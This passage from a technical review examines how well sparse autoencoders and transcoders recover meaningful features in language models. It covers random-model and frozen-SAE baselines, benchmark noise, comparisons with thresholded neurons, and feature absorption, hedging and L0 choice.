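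The features of trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens, which is 0 for a feature active on a single token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features were more abstract. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. But entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

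Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show SAEs finding anything extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra. This result also depends on model size. Random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model.

### Board games

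Text is full of tokens that already mean something, so a stricter test would check whether features capture information that no single token contains. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) had already built such a test from chess and Othello in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained language models to predict the next move from lists of moves that never show the board, so a model has to infer where the pieces are. The researchers know the true position, so they could check features against it. For chess, they used 768 possible facts, one for each kind of piece on each square.

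They used two scores, both based on F1, which combines the share of a detector's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Coverage is the average, across all facts, of the best F1 score any single feature achieves for each fact. For board reconstruction, they first selected features that were right about some fact at least 95 percent of the time, then used those features to rebuild the board in new games.

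| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained models score far higher than the untrained ones. Coverage is still only about half, which makes sense if many features detect combinations of pieces. A feature for "knight on f3 and bishop on g2" is reliable when active but misses most positions with a knight on f3. The probes recover almost all of the board from the trained models, so the SAEs lose some of that information.

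Shortcuts can inflate a test's scores even when the true state is known. Shi and colleagues point to a layer-1 result from the chess experiments, where board reconstruction reached 0.52 although probes found little board information. The score fell to 0.01 when pieces on their starting squares were excluded.

Heap and colleagues think board games are a poor guide to language, because a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork can be common. This difference would explain why the same control gives opposite results in the two settings. It also suggests that language benchmarks need more questions whose answers a model has to compute.

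### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and restricted the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction, and the encoder learns when to activate it.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine a feature's activation pattern stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
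- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained these on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They report that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing here measures how accurately the single best feature separates texts with and without a known property, such as a profession. Causal editing means changing feature values so that the model alters one fact about a subject but not others.

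These figures come from different baselines. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 features active per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs.

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
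| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing. For interpretability, the paper's abstract reports 0.87 without naming a baseline, and its text reports 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, though these included one for the names of sports teams.

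No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, and even on individual tests, "match" overstates the results. Over all layers and models, with three training runs each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't establish equality, because three runs can easily miss a real difference.

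Causal editing is also uninformative at two of the three layers. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5. Trained SAEs and baselines both scored close to 0.5 at layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, so the trained SAEs had almost no success for a baseline to match. At layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is not far above the score for doing nothing.

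### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, but it is not really random. A direction d that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is at right angles to r and training is free to choose it. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the learned part u can hold 36 percent of the squared length. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature direction. By pointing u at that feature, training can raise the cosine to about 0.6.

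Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature direction lies within the permitted range of at least one of the 73,728 random starts. They take this as formal evidence that the baseline scores well without learning meaningful directions. The calculation rules out a soft-frozen direction that coincides with the feature, but such a direction could still have moved a long way towards it.

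Their experiment with tighter limits shows how much the learned part matters. The table also includes the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Squared length free to move | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
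| no limit (fully trained) | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Letting training set a tenth of each direction's squared length closes about 60 percent of the gap in explained variance between frozen and trained directions, and about three quarters of the gap in causal editing. A soft-frozen SAE is therefore better described as a trained SAE with a constraint than as a random one.

Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because, in one ordinary training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of the steps, against 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to their random starts. Evidently, the directions don't have to move much for reconstruction to be good. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own directions, since even a soft-frozen direction is still mostly random.

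The fully frozen baselines also learn something because, as Shi and colleagues point out, whatever a baseline leaves unfrozen still gets trained. When the decoder is frozen, the whole encoder is still trained, and the encoder alone determines when a feature is active. Interpretability scores and sparse probing depend only on when features are active and how strongly, so freezing the decoder doesn't randomize what they measure. Good scores on these tests show that a feature can have a clear activation pattern even if its direction is meaningless. This matters for steering, which adds the direction to the model's activations but would rely on a label that describes only the activation pattern.

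For probing, the frozen encoder is the fairer null test. With the single best feature, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Random activation patterns thus achieved over 60 percent of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute results like this to dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of random patterns some will fit almost any concept fairly well. If trained features complement each other better than random ones, these chance fits should help less when probing uses the best five features. The trained SAE's lead was larger in that test, where it scored 0.85 and the frozen encoder scored 0.73.

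A frozen decoder also did markedly worse than trained dictionaries in a causal test on a narrower task. Shi and colleagues describe these experiments by Makelov and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The test measures whether editing a few features has the same effect as swapping in the activation from a sentence with different names. The task is useful because the researchers know in advance what each edit should achieve.

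### Recovering known features

Null tests can show that a score is uninformative, but not how many true features an SAE has found. To measure that, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and created artificial activation vectors by adding together about 20 active features at a time, with strengths near 1. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so the size and sparsity matched the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

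| | Explained variance | TopK recovery | Recovery by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | about 0.67 for the other three | 99.9% | almost none |
| Some features much rarer than others | about 0.71 for all four | 43% | 7–9% |

With equally common features, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every example, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one.

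In the more realistic case, the probability that a feature is active ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 percent, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. With this distribution, the most common 7 to 9 percent of features account for roughly 50 to 60 percent of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nine features in ten.

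Features are hard to recover in this setting because random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap with a cosine of about 0.1. When 20 features are active, the other 19 add noise of about 0.1 × √19, or 0.44, to a reading of any one feature. Overlaps between random directions in Gemma would be about a fifth as large. The true features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in language. The recovery rates of 7 to 9 percent are therefore not estimates for real models, but they show that a method can reconstruct its input well and have the correct sparsity while finding few of the true features.

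Other artificial data give milder results. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five designs on data with 16,384 features, some arranged in hierarchies. He paired each SAE direction with a different true feature, and the average cosine within pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Nearly all the SAEs scored above 0.99 when he probed for single features using the best 16 SAE features, so probing did not distinguish better SAEs from worse ones.

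### Can the benchmarks detect a difference?

The probing and editing tests in these comparisons come from the SAEBench suite. According to Shi and colleagues, it scores more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics, which often disagree. For example, larger dictionaries improve reconstruction and interpretability for every design but make most designs worse at removing misleading cues. On targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting the features for one category leaves related categories unaffected, SAEs on a random transformer scored higher than SAEs on a trained one. SAEBench's developers caution that this metric is scored relative to how well probes work on each model, and probes on the random model start out much weaker.

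Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its tests and recommends dropping targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. When these two tests delete 500 features at a time, SAEs score worse the longer they train. Chanin also ran spurious correlation removal on artificial data, using the standard setting of ten deleted features. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

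The audit cites the frozen baselines without directly addressing them, but its noise measurements are relevant to them. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE. Averaging over three runs, as Korznikov and colleagues did, lowers the threshold, but their scores also vary from one training run to the next. The small gap on this test may therefore reflect the test's imprecision more than the quality of the SAEs.

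Noise matters even more when researchers compare similar designs. The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 across four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across four variants of one design, so a variant that won on one metric was hardly more likely to win on another. A newer probing test in the suite, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, has a threshold of only 0.004 for single features. It could settle whether the frozen decoder's slightly lower probing score reflects a real difference.

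## Could individual neurons serve as the units after all?

Most comparisons so far have put neurons at a disadvantage. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, while the neurons it was compared with usually kept every small activation. In some studies, the "neurons" were only coordinates of the residual stream. Since 2025, several groups have treated neurons the same way as features and found a much smaller gap between the two. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons.

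### Turning a layer into a dictionary

Most recent open language models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input x and multiplies them:

a = σ(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

The function σ is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. The neuron then adds its fixed output direction d, scaled by a, to the layer's output.

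The activation a can be negative because u can be, and the two signs can have different meanings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose activation is negative on plural English subjects such as "they" and positive, though less cleanly, on plural Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "are able to". As one unit this neuron is polysemantic, but splitting it by sign gives two units with clearer meanings.

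After the split, each half responds mainly to one input direction. Strong activations mostly occur when g is positive, where a is roughly g · u. A small change in x then changes a most along the direction

u · w_gate + g · w_up

This points along w_up + w_gate when u ≈ g, and along w_up − w_gate when u ≈ −g. These two directions are analogous to encoder rows in an SAE, and d and −d to decoder columns.

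The last step keeps only the k strongest activations in the layer and sets the rest to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski used k from 32 to 128. One layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and writes to a space of 2,560 dimensions. The split doubles the neurons into a dictionary of 20,480 units, eight times the number of dimensions, without any training.

### Scores on standard benchmarks

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports SAEBench results for neurons thresholded in this way but not split by sign. The table shows results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

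| Units | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.70 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.64 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 1.00 |
| Top 10 neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.16 |
| All neurons, random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 1.00 |

Thresholding makes neurons nearly as interpretable as SAE features, but ten neurons reproduce little of the layer's output and do worse at probing than a layer with random weights. The comparison also lacks a thresholded version of the random layer, so some of the rise from 0.710 to 0.772 could come from sparsity alone. Paulo and colleagues had found SAE features much more interpretable than even thresholded neurons, so the size of SAEs' advantage depends on the models and tests chosen.

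One author also inspected 50 units of each kind, without knowing which kind each was, by reading the ten passages that activated each unit most strongly. The author could interpret 18 of the thresholded neurons, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word; for broader concepts, the counts were 9, 9 and 11.

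### Circuits built from neurons

A good unit should also help explain how a model performs a task. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the model's behaviour on that task. Arora and colleagues used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". They measured how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, a quantity m, and scored a circuit C by

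faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the preference of the intact model, m(C) is the preference when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average, and m(∅) is the preference when every unit in the model is set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the whole preference. A second score, completeness, measures whether setting the circuit's units to their averages destroys the preference.

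Earlier work had concluded that circuits built from neurons had to be far larger than those built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues traced most of this difference to which values were treated as neurons. The earlier baseline used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where no activation function makes the individual coordinates special. Using the activations inside the layer instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap. It treats the nonlinear steps as multipliers fixed at their current values, so every unit can be scored in one backward pass.

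With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at each token. SAE circuits were no smaller, even though they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

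These experiments show that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that those neurons are monosemantic. If a neuron responds to both plural subjects and chemistry, testing it on sentences about secretaries and cars won't reveal its response to chemistry. A small circuit on a narrow task can therefore consist of polysemantic neurons. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example were also chosen by hand because their descriptions made sense.

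### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If single neurons already account for much of a layer's computation, a transcoder trained to imitate the layer might learn features that match them. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the experiment. In most of the transcoders they examined, these features form a separate cluster, so the cutoff is not entirely arbitrary.

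The study covered 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows results from two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, using a cutoff of 0.6 and transcoders of equal size.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
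| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The second column is much larger because neuron features are, on average, active more than ten times as often as other features. The larger models also have more neurons to copy. At a cutoff of 0.7, neuron features' share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, ranged from 14 to 59 percent and exceeded half in 7 of the 13 transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, the share rose from near zero in the earliest layers to over half by the middle of the model.

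These figures seem to conflict with older ones. Templeton and colleagues found almost no resemblance in meaning between a sample of their features and the neurons that best matched them. But they used an SAE on the residual stream, which combines the output of many layers, while a transcoder imitates one layer's neurons. Ye and colleagues compared a transcoder with the layer it imitates, and only 3.2 percent of its features closely matched a neuron, while 66 percent matched none. They required a cosine of 0.9, worked exactly halfway through the model, and counted every feature equally, however often it was active. Their results and those of Shabalin and Piotrowski both show that most features in a dictionary are not neurons. The disagreement disappears once features are weighted by how often they are active.

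A neuron feature is also more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as the neuron it matched, even after thresholding.

### Which features reflect the layer's computation?

A neuron is part of the original computation by definition, but a transcoder feature may only help predict the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran several tests to see which kind of unit better preserves what the model does.

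In their first test, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP layers with sparse units and measured output divergence, the difference between the new model's next-token probabilities and the original's. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced replacement models built from transcoders that write to several layers, had found that thresholded neurons did worse than transcoders on output divergence and reconstruction error. Shabalin and Piotrowski initially found the same. In Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction error of thresholded neurons exceeded the variance of the layer's output, so always predicting the layer's average output would have given a lower error. They then trained a linear map W to correct each layer's output. With this correction, neurons had lower output divergence than transcoders but still had higher reconstruction error. Further corrections lowered the reconstruction error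 without improving the divergence, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

The correction is a substantial addition, with about 6.6 million numbers per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Multiplying the summed output by W is the same as replacing each neuron's output direction d with Wd, so the corrected neurons no longer write in the model's own directions. W was also trained directly to reduce output divergence, the measure on which the neurons then beat the transcoders, which received no such correction. The result shows that the strongest neuron activations carry enough information to predict the model's output well, but not that they can do so without the correction.

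Another test used the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. The test can detect a transcoder that gets the right output in the wrong way. Suppose a layer returns x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. A transcoder that returns x₂ makes no errors on those data, but its Jacobian is (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.

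In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, thresholded neurons matched or outperformed the full transcoder. They have a built-in advantage because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of its neurons' contributions, and thresholding keeps some of those contributions intact. This advantage less easily explains why the other features agreed so little with the layer. However, a Jacobian describes only small changes around one input, and features could matter for larger changes.

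Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run contained one with similar encoder and decoder directions. The table shows results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Transcoder | Neuron features | Recurring features | Recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 8,100 | 9,800 | 78% |
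| TopK, 256,000 features | 14,200 | 20,400 | 62% |
| TopK, 1 million features | 11,500 | 22,000 | 48% |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 13,000 | 67,000 | at most 19% |

In the TopK transcoders, about nine in ten neuron features recurred, while very few of the others did. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude in their abstract that only neuron features have "a stable correspondence" with something in the layer. The JumpReLU result contradicts a general claim that only neuron features recur, because at least 54,000 other features recurred too, and the paper does not explain them. The instability of TopK transcoders may also be partly a training problem. In one of them, features that did not match a neuron kept a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions. A feature that keeps much of its random starting direction is unlikely to recur when training starts from a different one.

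Arithmetic gives a more direct test of what the features do. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them cut accuracy from about 94 to 24 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output. The output directions of 63 of these closely matched those of neurons. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6 percent. Removing only the 63 reduced it to 75.2 percent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing the 24 along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 points, so the 24 apparently carry information that matters once the features that match neurons are gone.

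### Where neurons fall short

Thresholding does not make neurons monosemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two units, then asked it which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they were sampled from the whole range of activations that survived the threshold. Like other tests on top examples, the first comparison leaves out weaker activations.

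One neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B activates strongly on "red", but also on "transparent", "visibility" and "redirect". A transcoder trained by Shabalin and Piotrowski contains a feature that responds only to "red". The feature's output direction is roughly a mixture of this neuron, a neuron for colours in general, and two neurons that respond to similar-sounding or similarly spelled words. The mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.58 for the first neuron alone. In this case, the transcoder separates meanings that no single neuron separates. But a published transcoder for the same layer has a neuron feature that responds to both "red" and "transparent", so a feature that copies a neuron can also copy its polysemanticity.

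Transcoders show their clearest advantage over neurons in the first six layers, on two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the single unit that best distinguished passages containing the phrase from similar ones. They then checked whether the passage that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 percent of phrases when the units were transcoder features and 0.0 percent when they were neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7 and 0.6 percent. An ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen scored only 2.6 percent, so the advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained.

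The neurons do contain the information, since a probe that combined eight of them ranked a passage with the phrase above one without it at least 98 percent of the time. This matches the earlier finding about "social security". On 113 other classification tasks, the best single neuron outperformed the best single transcoder feature on average in all nine comparisons that Shabalin and Piotrowski made. But good probing scores can't establish that a unit stands for a concept, because a neuron can help to classify passages while responding most strongly to something else.

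How far neurons fall short also depends on the model's design. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of each MLP layer into many small blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. The neurons in these blocks passed the phrase test in 20.1 percent of cases, close to the rate for the Qwen transcoder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduces the model's capability.

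## Does a feature respond every time its concept is present?

Using a feature to detect a concept can produce two kinds of error. The feature may be active when the concept is absent (a false alarm), which lowers its precision, the share of its activations that are correct. It may also be inactive when the concept is present (a miss), which lowers its recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that it detects. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes these errors with sets. If C is the set of inputs that contain the concept and N is the set that activate the feature, false alarms are in N but not C, and misses are in C but not N.

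Interpretability scores mostly measure precision, because they start from N. Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in 1,000, and a feature is active on only half of the passages that contain it, so its recall is 50 percent. An evaluator tests the feature's description on ten passages that activate it and ten random ones that don't. All ten active passages contain the concept. The chance that any of the inactive ones contains it is about 10 × 0.0005, or 0.5 percent, so the description will get a perfect score 199 times out of 200. Graded sampling doesn't help, because a missed case has no activation. To measure recall, a researcher has to start from C, which requires labels that don't come from the feature.

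### How absorption works

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a systematic cause of low recall called feature absorption. It arises when a specific property always comes with a general one, as the word "short" always starts with S. The general feature is inactive wherever a certain specific feature is active, and the specific feature's direction includes the general property.

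Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for the word "short". The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and each property has strength 1 when present. The activation vector is then g for a word like "snake" and g + s for "short". The table compares two ways of representing these words.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | g and s | g and (g + s)/√2 |
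| Activations on "snake" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| L1 cost of "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active features on "short" | 2 | 1 |

The solutions with and without absorption both reconstruct the two words exactly, so the reconstruction error doesn't favour either. The L1 penalty favours absorption. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active features to reconstruct something else.

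The exception comes from the general feature's encoder row, which changes from g to g − s. Its dot product with "snake" is still 1, but its dot product with "short" is 1 − 1 = 0, so the feature now detects "starts with S, except for 'short'". The feature's decoder direction is still g, so a researcher who looked only at that direction would miss the exception.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, derive the cost when the specific feature takes over a share α of the general property. In this example it is

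(1 − α) + √(α² + 1)

which falls steadily from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1. Every step towards absorption therefore lowers the penalty.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with synthetic data in which a general property was present on 25 percent of inputs and a second property on 5 percent. The SAE recovered both directions when the properties occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed solution when the second occurred only together with the first. The general feature then had perfect precision but only 80 percent recall, because it missed the 5 of every 25 cases in which the second property was also present.

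Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the general property's strength vary slightly, the general feature's activation was 0.22 on inputs with both properties at full strength, and 0 when the general property's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy either. In another test, the specific property occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, and the general feature's activation was 0.67 on inputs with both properties, compared with 1 when the general property occurred alone.

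### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in a language model using the first letter of each token, a property with a known answer for every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. They used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

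No SAE matched the probes' F1 score. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have features with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although a probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for variants of "short" was active instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

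Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, and no other feature had a comparable effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from the feature, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the part of the feature that carried the general property.

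To calculate an absorption rate, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for that letter were inactive. (A letter can have several, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase l.) They counted a word as absorbed if another feature, whose direction overlapped with the probe's, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. This probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the general property.

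Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. Rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The method works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it gives its answer.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that small dictionaries have a different problem, which they call hedging. If an SAE has a feature for one property but none for a correlated property, it mixes some of the second property into the first feature.

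Hedging occurs because training minimizes reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has a single feature and no offsets, and g occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with s on another 10 percent. A feature with direction g leaves a squared error of 1 whenever s is present, or 0.1 on average. The best direction is about 0.96g + 0.29s, which lowers the average error to 0.07 because it recovers part of s while reconstructing g only slightly less well.

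If s also occurs alone, this feature responds to it with a strength of 0.29, a false alarm. If the two properties rarely occur together, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of s, and the feature responds less strongly when both are present. Hedging can thus cause both false alarms and misses. In the synthetic tests, a strong L1 penalty prevented hedging for positively correlated properties, but not for hierarchical or negatively correlated ones.

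To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature had also been representing a missing one, its direction should change once the missing feature is added. They measured how much farther the old directions moved along the new ones than expected by chance. In one case, a new feature for style files in web pages changed an existing feature for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link such files. Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but never reached zero.

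### The wrong L0

An SAE can also mix features when its dictionary is large enough but its L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, many of the SAE's latents were still correct, but others mixed features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

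At the low setting, the mixtures reconstruct the data better than the true features do. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0. With only five active features, a correct dictionary must leave out much of each input, whereas a mixed feature can approximate several correlated properties at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

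Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. At low L0, such a plot would rank the perfect dictionary below one that mixes features. SAEs whose L0 started too high, at 20, and fell to 11 during training found the correct features, but those whose L0 started too low, at 2, and rose to 11 did not fully recover.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Mixing gives features shared components, which makes their directions more similar and raises this average. In the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best sparse probing results. They conclude that the L0 of most SAEs in common use is too low.

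A correct L0 is unlikely to be enough. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, L0 and dictionary size both matched the data, yet most designs missed nearly all the true features. There may also be no single best L0. In the first-letter task, some letters had their highest F1 at an L0 of 30 to 50, while rare letters such as Z had theirs at the lowest L0 available.

### Designs that reduce absorption

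Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their smaller dictionaries must reconstruct the input without the extra features in the larger ones. Suppose a small dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but no feature for "short". On the word "short", its squared error is 1 if the general feature is active and 2 if it is not, so training favors keeping that feature active. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic data to show that general features stay active alongside specific ones in a Matryoshka SAE. In an ordinary SAE trained on a model of children's stories, by contrast, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" when the dictionary grew from 300 to 1,000 features.

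The nested dictionaries are narrow, however, so they are prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific property to the general feature's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved probing over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But one set of weights cannot balance hedging and absorption for every pair of features. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) add in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that Matryoshka features can still be redundant and that the extra reconstructions require more computation during training.

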